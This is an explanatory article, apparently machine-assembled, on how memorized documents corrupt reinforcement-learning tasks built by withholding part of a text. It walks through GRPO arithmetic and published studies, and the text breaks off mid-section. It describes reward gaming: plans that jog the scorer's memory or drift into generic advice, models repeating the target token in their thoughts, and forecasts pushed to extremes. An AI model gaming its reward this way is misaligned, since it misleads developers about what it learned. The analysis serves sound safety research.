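# When a model has already memorized the document withheld from it in training

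## Training tasks made by hiding part of a known document

A withheld-document task trains a language model by removing part of an existing text, asking the model to work out the missing part, and grading its attempt against the original. The missing part may be the next chapter of a novel, the method of a scientific paper, or a formula in the solution to a mathematics problem. Several research groups published tasks of this kind in 2025, mostly to train models on work that no simple program can mark right or wrong. However, the document may already have been in the enormous collection of text that the model learned from. If so, the model can answer from memory and be rewarded for recall, when the designers meant to reward reasoning.

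### How reinforcement learning rewards an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it generates text one token at a time. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the sum of log P(token | all tokens before it) over the whole text.

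Reinforcement learning comes later and needs no text to imitate. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and writes several different answers. A grader, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model, gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable, and the process repeats with another task.

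A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) restates it, answer i in a group of answers to the same task gets the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where Rᵢ is the answer's own reward. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the grader gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that round. This is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*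 (2025) explains, GRPO often runs with many answers per prompt: an answer counts only by comparison with its peers. Full versions add terms that keep any one update from moving the policy too far. Only the rewards enter the formula, though. How the policy arrived at an answer does not.

When an answer can be checked, a program can easily grade it by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the submitted code against a set of tests. Training on these grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for much of the progress of language models in mathematics and programming.

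A story has no correct answer to compare it with. Gurung and Lapata (2025) paid people who work in creative writing to judge pairs of machine-written chapters for *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. Each comparison took half an hour on average, and the judges agreed only moderately better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 for overall quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The training set has 1,004 chapters, and the model being trained writes 16 plans for each, so a single pass produces about 16,000 plans. At half an hour per plan, human grading would take about 8,000 hours.

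Research plans are even harder to check, because the real test of a plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive in most sciences and can be unethical in medicine. Mathematical proofs pose a related problem, because the steps are what matter and there is often no final number for a program to check. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) starts from this problem.

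### Using the missing part as the answer key

Many good chapters, sound research methods and correct proofs have already been written, and they can serve as answers for training tasks. A task builder (a person, or more often a program) splits a document in two and shows the policy one part. The grader keeps the other part and scores each answer by how well it agrees with it. No one has to label anything, and the supply of tasks is as large as the supply of documents. The same method turns news stories into forecasting questions by hiding the outcome, and some designs take their documents from the pretraining corpus itself.

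These tasks all assume that the model has not already learned the hidden part. Withholding the last chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* hides very little from a model trained on the novel and many summaries of it.

Three terms describe how the assumption can fail. Contamination is the presence of a task's answer, or of text that reveals the answer, in the model's training data. A review that gives away a book's ending contaminates a next-chapter task just as the book itself does. Memorization is the storage of a specific text or fact in the model's weights in a form the model can later use or reproduce. Either can occur without the other, since models retain only some of their training data. The knowledge cutoff is the date on which a model's training data end, according to its developer. A document written after the cutoff should be safe, and task builders rely heavily on this date.

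### The next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata collected 30 novels published in 2024 or later, averaging 139,000 tokens each. They assigned whole books, not chapters, to training (22), validation (4) and testing (4), because the policy might learn the style or plot of a particular book.

For each chapter, the policy's prompt contains a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, character sheets for the three main characters, the full text of the preceding chapter, and a synopsis of the chapter to come. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes the sketch and the running summary from chapter summaries on SuperSummary, a commercial study-guide site. The synopsis averages 7.4% of the length of the chapter. For chapter 15 of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, it includes Peter telling Carl that his son is missing. The prompt therefore gives the policy a rough account of what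 happens, but the chapter itself is hidden, including how the scene unfolds, who speaks, and what the narrator notices.

The policy does not write the chapter. It reasons about the story information and produces a detailed plan, and a frozen copy of the starting model, which training never changes, tests whether the plan helps to predict the real chapter. The yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really occurred, average the logarithms over the N tokens, reverse the sign, and exponentiate:

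PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Gurung and Lapata compute the perplexity of the true chapter twice, once with the plan in the frozen model's prompt and once without it. The improvement is the percentage by which the plan brings it down:

I = [1 − PPL(chapter | story information and plan) / PPL(chapter | story information)] × 100

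The method is called Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. A plan earns 0 if it improves the prediction by less than 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and the full reward of 1 at 2% or more. Even the lowest threshold was beyond the average plan before training, which made the prediction 0.06% worse. Small changes per token also add up over a long text. In a chapter of 2,500 tokens, a 2% fall in perplexity makes the whole chapter about 10²² times more probable.

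After training, Gurung and Lapata asked human judges to compare chapters that the frozen model wrote from different plans. The preference probability for the trained 7-billion-parameter policy was 76.5% against the same model with no plan, and 64.7% against plans from an untrained policy. Each figure rests on only 20 comparisons. The improvement score correlated weakly with human preference (ρ = 0.33 over 60 judgments).

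That leaves plenty of room between a plan that raises the score and a good plan. One sample from the trained policy, for a chapter in which girls at a home for unwed mothers try out a spell, starts sensibly. It then runs ahead to the heroine's reunion with her daughter, presumably taken from the whole-story sketch, and trails off into near-identical sentences about closure. It improved the prediction by 2.58%, enough for full reward. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, later reported that the reward also pushed plans toward generic writing advice, which helps a little with any chapter of any book. Their remedy subtracts a multiple of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

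R = I(true chapter) − γ × I(random chapter)

The proportion of distinct words in the final plans roughly tripled, from 0.046 to 0.136. The correction removes credit for vagueness, but it would not remove credit for a plan recalled from the novel, which is as specific as a plan can be.

Gurung and Lapata chose recent books "to mitigate information leakage". In a footnote, they give a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 and report that the Qwen 2.5 models were released in 2024 and show "little evidence of data contamination". Llama only writes summaries and character sheets, while Qwen is the policy, the model whose memory could spoil the reward. Yet the footnote includes no cutoff for Qwen and no description of how they looked for contamination. The books may well have been new to Qwen, since many came out in the first half of 2024 and a novel a few months old has had little time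 to spread across the web, but the publication dates alone do not establish this.

### A research plan graded against an unseen paper

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) applies the idea to science. The policy receives only the problem from a published paper, while the paper's solution is hidden.

A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, builds the task. It reads the whole paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes a research goal describing the situation the researchers faced, a rubric of 15 things a valid plan must include, and a reference solution. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps the best candidate. Llama-4-Maverick is instructed to leave out trivial details and specific numerical results, since nobody could predict those from the goal.

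The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, then writes plans, eight per goal. It may think for as long as it likes, but the final plan has to fit into 750 words. Without that limit, early runs drifted toward longer and longer plans, because a longer plan touches more rubric items. A frozen copy of the starting policy does the grading, with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it. For each item it also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which rule out vague proposals, overlooked flaws and the like, and an item counts only if that part breaks none of them. The reward is

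(satisfied items / all items) − (1 if the plan breaks the format)

Goel and colleagues use a model to grade plans written by later versions of itself. They rely on the fact that checking a plan against a list drawn from the real paper is easier than coming up with the plan.

In one of their examples, the goal is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. Five of the ten rubric items restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other five are not in the goal, and include learning by trial and error, a mechanism that keeps the exploration diverse, and a rule for stopping once successive versions of the documentation no longer change much. A capable planner might think of these, but they are also features of the method in the paper, so a policy that remembered the paper could simply list them.

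The paper-specific rubric items account for much of the improvement from training. In tests on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the starting model satisfied 12.0% of rubric items. This rose to 20.9% after training with the general guidelines alone and 29.7% after training with both the guidelines and the rubric. The test uses the same kind of rubric as the training, which favours the policy trained with the rubric. Training the policy directly to reproduce the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4%. Similarly, when Gurung and Lapata trained a model on the text of the chapters, it ended up repeating itself. Results like these are the main argument for withholding a document as an answer key instead of training on it. For the 30-billion-parameter policy, Goel and colleagues also had 25 machine-learning experts spend 225 hours evaluating plans for 100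 goals, and the experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of their judgments.

The paper discusses contamination almost entirely in relation to its tests. Its test set of preprints dates from August and September 2025, after the release of every model studied. For medical papers, which date from March 2023 onward, it acknowledges that some contamination is possible but argues that a gain from further training would still show the value of the method. The training goals come from machine-learning conference papers of 2023 to 2025 and from preprints of 2024, all public before the policy's release, and the paper acknowledges that the starting model had "potentially" trained on earlier papers. The closest thing to a safeguard is a line in the task builder's instructions asking for insights the model had not encountered before. But that model is Llama-4-Maverick, and its judgment of what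 is new is weak evidence of what Qwen had read.

### Missing formulas in a worked solution

Wang and colleagues hide the smallest parts in their method, MR-RLVR. They start from mathematics problems with complete written solutions, half from a collection of theorems and half from a collection of calculations. A language model marks the key formulas and theorem names in each solution, and the task builder replaces them with blanks. To avoid trivial exercises, the researchers keep only solutions with at least seven blanks. The model being trained receives the problem and the solution with its blanks, reasons about what belongs in each, and returns a list of formulas in order.

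The grader picks h of the blanks at random and averages how well the policy's entries match the originals:

r = (1/h) × Σ match(policy's formula, original formula)

A program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions does the matching, with similarity of wording as a fallback. A companion task shuffles the steps of a solution, and the reward is the share of steps that the policy puts back in the right place. Ordinary training on problems with checkable final answers follows this stage.

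In one example, the problem asks for a hexadecimal number A that satisfies an equation involving addition and XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The policy correctly fills one blank with A = 0x81010100. For another, it writes that 0x7EFEFEFF XOR A equals 0xFFFFFFFF, and the grader marks this wrong because the original solution has a plus sign there. Both statements are true, because the two numbers have no 1 in the same position, so adding them and XORing them give the same result. The grader's decision is defensible, since the surrounding text asked for an addition, but the policy still lost its reward for a mathematically correct answer that differed from the document.

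Training produced modest gains, which were largest in relative terms on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 2.76% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 2.03% after ordinary GRPO training alone.

Wang and colleagues address one kind of leak, in which a later part of a solution reveals a formula that the task builder has blanked out earlier. The solutions to the calculation problems came from DeepSeek models, which often check their own work and can repeat the formula when they do. Wang and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite those solutions without the repetition. They do not discuss whether Qwen, the model being trained, had seen the problems or their solutions in pretraining. The rewriting makes it unlikely that Qwen had seen these exact sentences, but it leaves the formulas unchanged. Qwen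 may have seen those already, since a standard theorem has the same formulas in every textbook.

### Three kinds of recall

Task designs differ greatly in what a policy must remember to get the reward without reasoning.

Verbatim recall is the reproduction of a text word for word, and researchers have studied it most because it is the easiest to test. Under the most practical of several definitions listed in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a model has memorized a passage if, given the beginning, it produces the exact continuation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) sets the lengths at 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, and applies the test to the Pythia models, whose training data are open to inspection. The paper also questions whether so strict a criterion is robust. A single changed comma fails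 the test, although, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, a passage that differs from the original only in punctuation is still memorized in any useful sense. Under that article's looser definition, a model has memorized specific sequences from its training data if training has led it to give them unusually high probability. Verbatim recall of a line or two would be enough to fill a blank in a worked solution.

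Recalling the gist of a document means knowing what it contains but not its wording. A model may be able to relate the plot of a novel, or explain how a method works, and still fail every 32-token test on the source. This seems to be the usual case. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests the two kinds of recall separately, by asking models to continue training passages exactly and by asking them about facts that appeared only in those passages. It reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any document that contains it. A chapter plan or a research plan requires only the gist. A chapter plan of about a hundred tokens has no room for the chapter's prose, and a rubric that checks a research plan for a stopping rule accepts any wording. The policy doesn't need to have read the original either. It could learn the gist of a novel from study guides like the ones behind Gurung and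 Lapata's summaries, or the gist of a paper from a blog post.

A still weaker form of recall is remembering only the outcome, such as who won or what the number was, without how or why it came about. A model can learn the outcome from any later text that mentions it, even if the withheld document is not in the training data. Knowing the outcome helps little with writing a plan, and Gurung and Lapata's policy already gets the chapter's rough outcome in its prompt. But for a forecasting question, the outcome is the whole answer, often a single yes or no.

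## How a remembered document changes what the reward teaches

A remembered answer earns the same reward as an equally good reasoned one, so what the model learns depends on how the remembered answers score relative to the others in their group.

### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question about a document it has partly memorized. In two of them it recalls the document, and both are right. In the other six it reasons from the material in the prompt, and one is right. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the group mean is 0.375. The three right answers, whether recalled or reasoned, each get an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and the five wrong ones get −0.375 each. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scales all eight advantages by the same factor.) The six reasoned answers have an average advantage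 of about −0.21, so the update makes recall more probable and reasoning, on the whole, less probable.

Without the two recalled answers, the mean reward of the remaining six is 0.167. The right answer gets +0.833, each wrong answer gets −0.167, and these six values average zero. Including the recalled answers therefore reduces the credit for reasoning that works and more than doubles the penalty for reasoning that fails.

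The same sum can be done for any mixture. Let q be the share of answers that rely on recall, a the success rate of recall, and b the success rate of reasoning. Then the average advantages are

recalled answers: (1 − q)(a − b)

reasoned answers: −q(a − b)

With a = 1 and b = 1/6, as in the example, the numbers develop like this as recall spreads:

| Share of answers that recall | Mean reward | Average advantage of a recalled answer | Average advantage of a reasoned answer |
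|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.208 |
| 50% | 0.583 | +0.417 | −0.417 |
| 75% | 0.792 | +0.208 | −0.625 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | none left |

In the last row all eight answers are right, so the policy learns nothing from the task. A document that the policy recalls every time therefore wastes computation but does little other damage. Documents it recalls only some of the time are the problem. A trainer who discards groups with identical rewards to save computation will remove the fully memorized documents and keep the ones the policy recalls only some of the time.

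The effect of the update depends on the difference a − b. If reasoning succeeds as often as recall, the update favours neither, and if the policy's memories are mostly wrong, it favours reasoning. The difference is largest on hard tasks, where reasoning usually fails, and those are the tasks a builder most wants to train on.

This calculation assumes that each answer takes only one of the two routes. Finding out whether real training strengthens recall requires experiments.

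### Reinforcement learning on trivia

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested recall by itself. They told three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without any written reasoning, and trained them with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They removed every test question that asked about a fact used in training, so the models could not raise their scores by learning the test facts during training. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% right to 46.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 34.1%. The average relative gain across the three models and three question sets was about 27%. The models showed no meaningful improvement on a fourth set, SimpleQA, where they could answer only about one in twenty questions before training.

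The extra right answers were mostly ones that a model already stored but rarely produced, and training made it give them first. Yang and colleagues had sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the test questions that a model at first got wrong, training corrected about 84% of those where at least 65 of the 128 samples were right, about 52% of those where 9 to 16 were right, and 6% to 13% of those where none was right. Given 256 attempts per question, the untrained models could usually produce the same facts.

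The most useful training questions were those whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Some of the missing answers appeared during training, and the reward reinforced them each time. The GRPO formula helps explain why so few successes had such a large effect. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while in a group with seven correct answers, each gets only +0.38.

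In a withheld-document task, the task builder could question the policy about the document 128 times and see no sign of memory, but training could still bring the memory up.

The trivia experiment establishes that a right/wrong reward can train recall, and that the improvement extends to facts outside the training set. But a trivia question gives the policy nothing to reason from, so the experiment does not establish that a policy able to either recall or reason will stop reasoning. Only the arithmetic above supports that claim.

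### Recall dressed up as reasoning

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar experiment but let the model reason before answering. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with groups of eight answers. An exact answer earned 1, a response that contained the right answer among other words earned 0.5, and a badly formatted response lost 0.1. The reward did not score the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, with smaller gains on four other question sets. The gain on one of these, SimpleQA, was too small to be statistically significant.

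The reasoning grew slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but Ma and Hewitt could not see that it had improved. In many cases where the trained model was right and the original was wrong, the trained model stated the right answer earlier. They caution that a model may answer early because it has correctly determined that it needs no further steps, which would be reasonable for a trivia question.

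On a withheld-document task, the same habit would be hard to spot. Suppose a policy remembers that a paper used a stopping rule, and writes three sentences explaining why any such system needs one. Those sentences receive the same advantage as the answer. They may also be sound, because it is much easier to justify a conclusion already known to be right. A grader that read both the reasoning and the answer would probably approve of both.

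Real answers will often mix recall and inference, and a graded reward can make even a small remembered detail count for a lot. Consider a research plan marked against ten rubric items, as in Goel and colleagues' training. In a group of eight plans, six satisfy five items each. The other two include two more features of the real paper, which the policy remembers, and satisfy seven. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.087, so the two plans with remembered features get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. A group with two entirely right answers and six entirely wrong ones would get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. In practice the scores of the other plans would vary too, which would mask some of the effect. But the policy does not need to remember much of a paper to benefit, and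 in forecasting a partial memory of the outcome can help disproportionately.

### When the reward is a likelihood

Gurung and Lapata's reward for a chapter plan works differently because the scorer is a frozen copy of the policy itself. If the policy has memorized the novel, its scorer has too. Two problems can be derived from the formula, but they are not experimental findings.

When the frozen model has memorized a chapter, even a well-reasoned plan may earn almost nothing, because the model needs little help predicting the text. Suppose the model's perplexity on an unfamiliar chapter is 20 without a plan. The full reward requires a 2% fall, to 19.6, which means removing about 0.7% of the model's uncertainty, measured in log-probability. If the model has nearly memorized the chapter and its perplexity starts at 1.2, the same 2% fall requires the plan to remove about 11% of the remaining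 uncertainty. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so no plan can earn the full reward if perplexity starts at 1.02 or less.

The opposite problem arises when the scorer has memorized much of the chapter but does not recall it from the prompt alone. A plan that only identifies the book, or hints at a scene, might then trigger that recall, lowering perplexity and earning a reward without any reasoning about the story. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that, after further supervised training, models could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books from plot descriptions alone. In Gurung and Lapata's setup, such a cue would add less, because the frozen model already sees the main characters' names and the whole preceding chapter, which should be enough to identify almost any novel it knows.

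If a cue does work, though, the group comparison magnifies its effect on training. If one of the 16 plans for a chapter cues the scorer's memory and earns 1 while the other 15 earn 0, the GRPO formula gives that plan an advantage of +3.87. A policy could therefore learn to write such plans without producing them very often by chance.

### Forecasting questions with known outcomes

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the case about lost incentives most directly in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a position paper in which they argue the point but do not test it. They want to train models to forecast events by searching for information and reasoning about it, so a training question is useful only if it exercises those abilities. When the policy already knows the outcome, searching and reasoning earn no extra reward, so neither ability improves.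 In the group comparison, an answer that follows ten searches and an answer from memory both earn the full reward, so their advantages are the same.

Lee and colleagues add that a forecasting reward is easy to earn for bad reasons anyway. A policy can move its forecast close to 0% or 100% and collect a high reward whenever it is right, even if nothing it found supports such confidence. They contrast this with mathematics and code, where they consider it nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound intermediate steps. The contrast holds for a new math problem, but it seems too strong for one whose final answer the policy remembers, because the policy can then give that answer without any intermediate steps.

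Besides wasting a question, remembered outcomes could teach the policy to be overconfident. When the policy has memorized the outcome, the forecast with the best Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome) is always 0% or 100%. Suppose the policy learns to make extreme forecasts for future events too. If an event's real probability is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 95% has an expected score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Whether training on remembered outcomes makes forecasts of future events more extreme is an open question.

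The obvious remedy is to use only events from after the policy's knowledge cutoff, but Lee and colleagues are reluctant to give up earlier events, which supply far more data. One of the two ways they suggest for using older events is to ask about things that models remember badly, especially comparisons. A model may know two research papers well but not know which one's idea did better on a given benchmark. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found that untrained systems did no better than chance on such pairs, while a model trained on about 7,000 older pairs reached 77% on pairs from after its cutoff.

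Their other suggestion is to add invented outcomes to the training data. The task builder picks a moment when the outcome was still uncertain, keeps the real news up to that moment, and has a language model write false articles that lead to the opposite result, such as a failed Starship launch in March 2024 when the real one succeeded. A policy then has to use the articles to have a chance of answering correctly, because its memory gives the wrong answer. To avoid misrepresenting how often things happen, the builder would use the real and invented versions in proportion to how likely each looked at the time. This is a clever way to make a − b negative, but it remains a proposal, and Lee and colleagues say it is also unknown whether practice on events the model remembers poorly improves forecasting in general.

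### Tasks cut from pretraining text

In forecasting, the policy cannot have memorized outcomes that occur after its training data ends. Some other designs lack this protection because they draw their tasks from the kind of text used in pretraining.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut off a document and ask the policy to reason about what comes next, then predict it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The policy makes eight attempts at each position, as in the earlier example of the eight answers, but the withheld part may be a single word. The documents are 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, taken from public websites. The policy is a 14-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5, and it could easily have been trained on many of these pages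 already.

The paper argues that the method promotes understanding "instead of merely memorizing next tokens". Its only relevant precaution is a filter that excludes positions from training where a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already predicts the next token with fairly high confidence. This removes phrases that anyone could complete. But larger models generally memorize more than small ones, so the filter may keep tokens that the smaller model can't predict but the 14-billion-parameter policy has memorized.

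After training, the policy correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens in held-out problems from the same collection, compared with 20.4% for ordinary prediction before training. Either better reasoning or better retrieval of pages the model had already seen could produce that result. A published sample of the trained policy's reasoning doesn't show which was responsible. It includes the phrase "perhaps in the original, the next part was an example", which could be a trace of memory, but it goes on to consider what educational texts usually do, which is a sensible way to guess.

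*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards predictions of whole sentences. The policy predicts the next sentence of a web text, or a missing sentence in the middle, and a second model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the real continuation. The wording doesn't have to match, so remembering the gist is enough to earn the reward. The texts include Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Li and colleagues removed material that overlapped with their tests, which protects the test scores, but they describe no check of whether the texts were already in the pretraining data of the Qwen3 and Llama models, which very likely included most of Wikipedia.

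Qwen3-4B still improved during this stage of training, gaining 8.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME. These gains would be hard to explain if memorization had made the reward completely useless, so the model can evidently still learn from familiar text.

What the reward teaches is less clear. KOR-Bench, one of the tests, aims to measure reasoning independently of prior knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained 6.0 points on it, but Qwen3-8B gained only 0.6 and Llama-3.2-3B only 0.3. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires extensive knowledge, Qwen3-8B gained 2.0 points and Llama-3.2-3B gained 11.6. This pattern would fit a method that partly trains models to recall stored facts, as the trivia experiments did, but three models are too few to say so with any confidence.

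### What subtracting a baseline removes

If a policy can do well on a familiar text without thinking, one might subtract whatever it achieves without thinking and reward only the rest. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward of this form. The model writes a thought before the next token of an ordinary document, and the thought earns

r = log P(next token | text so far, thought) − log P̄(next token | text so far)

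where P̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own recent versions, which sees no thought. A positive reward means that thinking made the real next token more probable.

At first sight this takes care of memory. If the model knows the token by heart, both terms are close to zero and so is the reward. But the training then compares each thought with the others for the same token:

Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)

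G is the number of thoughts in the group. The baseline is the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean from rᵢ cancels it.

Suppose a model half remembers a token and gives it a probability of 0.2 without thinking. Three thoughts leave the probability at 0.2, and a fourth identifies the source of the text and raises it to 0.8. If the no-thinking baseline is subtracted, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.39. Otherwise, they are −1.61 three times and −0.22. Either way, the fourth thought gets an advantage of +1.39 and the others get −0.46. Subtracting the baseline makes the reward easier to interpret and removes credit for what the model would have predicted anyway, but it does not change the advantage of a thought that works by jogging the model's memory.

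Memorized tokens do tend to drop out of RLP training, but for a different reason. Once a token's probability is near 1, no thought can raise it much further, so the helpful thoughts all earn about the same reward. The formula also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would magnify the tiny differences between them. As before, this leaves mostly half-remembered text to learn from.

According to Dong and colleagues, an older method, Quiet-STaR, also rewarded thoughts that helped to predict the next token, and models trained with it tended to exploit this reward by repeating the target token inside the thought. A model that remembers the text can do this more easily.

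Hatamizadeh and colleagues report solid gains. After training on a billion tokens of general text, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.0 on mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 after ordinary pretraining on the same text. Exposure to the documents alone cannot explain the difference. But, as with Li and colleagues' results, the comparison does not distinguish better reasoning from better recall.

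One experiment suggests that subtracting a baseline of this kind improves training. In *MemSifter*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) train a small model to search long records of past conversations and web research for the parts that a larger model needs for its current task. The reward depends on the larger model's score with those parts minus its score with no records. When the researchers removed the subtraction and rewarded the larger model's absolute score, performance fell on all eight test sets, by 2% to 12% in relative terms. They attribute the drop to the small model earning high rewards on tasks that the larger model could solve from its own knowledge, whatever records it received.

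The explanation is plausible and describes the failure discussed here, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The larger model holds the stored knowledge, but the small one is being trained. Tan and colleagues also use GRPO with six attempts per task, and the score without records is essentially the same for all six, so it should cancel, apart from chance variation between runs, as it does in RLP. If the larger model solves a task every time regardless of the records, all six attempts earn the same reward and none has an advantage.

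Something else must explain at least part of the drop. The change also removed the step-by-step credit that the small model received as each batch of records improved the result, which may be one cause. Task selection may be another, since Tan and colleagues favour training tasks on which the current score is near 0.2. If that score includes the subtraction, removing the subtraction would change which tasks the model trains on. A baseline could be useful for choosing tasks even though it cancels within a group, because a task builder can use it to discard tasks that a model solves without the evidence.

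### Is recall a legitimate skill?

Treating memory as a fault may seem odd, since people value experts largely for what they know, and a model that could not use its stored knowledge would be of little use. Ma and Hewitt train their model solely to improve recall. Their trivia-trained model even improved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, when given the standard prompt. They leave the reason open, but the result suggests that training recall need not weaken a model's other abilities.

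The effect of rewarding a memory depends largely on whether it would help with documents not yet written. Knowing how mathematicians usually evaluate an integral helps with future textbooks as much as with existing ones. Remembering that a particular paper used a stopping rule earns a reward only on that paper's task, yet the group comparison gives it the same credit.

How much harm this does depends on what the policy does with documents it has not memorized. In the example, if training has raised the share of recall to 75% and the policy also attempts to recall three out of four new documents, those attempts fail. Its success rate is then a quarter of 1/6, or about 4%, when reasoning every time would have given 17%. If the policy instead recalls only what it has stored, it reasons about new documents as it did before, and the harm is limited to wasted training. The benchmark gains of Li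 and colleagues and Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the outcome is not usually as bad as 4%. The trivia experiments do not distinguish between the two cases, because a model might have stored the answer to any of their questions.

The objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. When Wang and colleagues blank out the formula of a standard theorem, a policy that fills it in from memory is doing what a competent mathematician would do. Research planning is a mixed case, since good planning depends on knowing a field's methods but not on knowing what the hidden paper did. In forecasting, recalling the outcome has almost no value, because people will use the trained forecaster on events that have not happened yet.

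## Evidence from contaminated mathematics benchmarks

In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning could raise a model's mathematics scores without teaching it any mathematics, probably in large part by getting it to recall things it had memorized. They tested Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, mainly on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. The experiments measured the effect of memory on test scores, not on the training reward, but they are still relevant to withheld-document tasks, partly because Gurung and Lapata, Wang and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all trained Qwen2.5 models or descendants of them.

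### Rewards that ignored the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized for mathematics, on a separate collection of problems. Only the reward differed between runs. In the standard run, a correct answer earned 1. In another, a coin toss decided whether each answer earned 1 or 0. A third run rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer that the model tended to give before this training. A fourth rewarded any answer placed in a box, as the instructions asked, regardless of its content.

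Before training with rewards, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Training with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers 24.1, random rewards 21.4, and rewards for putting an answer in a box 13.8. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers.

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so whatever improved Qwen's score must already have been in the model. The reward in Yang and colleagues' trivia experiments, by contrast, distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

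Random rewards change the model in a consistent direction even though the advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of GRPO that discourages an update from moving a token's probability outside a range, here 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. Above the range, rewards stop pushing the token up but penalties still push it down. Below the range, the reverse holds. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. A token at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping affects it only below the lower limit, where the net push is upward. Over many updates, the model drifts toward what it already tended to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

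### Finishing a problem from its first 60%

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave a model only the beginning of each problem and let it continue. Their partial-prompt completion rate is the share of problems for which the model reproduces the rest of the problem exactly. Their partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share for which the continuation contains the right final answer.

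One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

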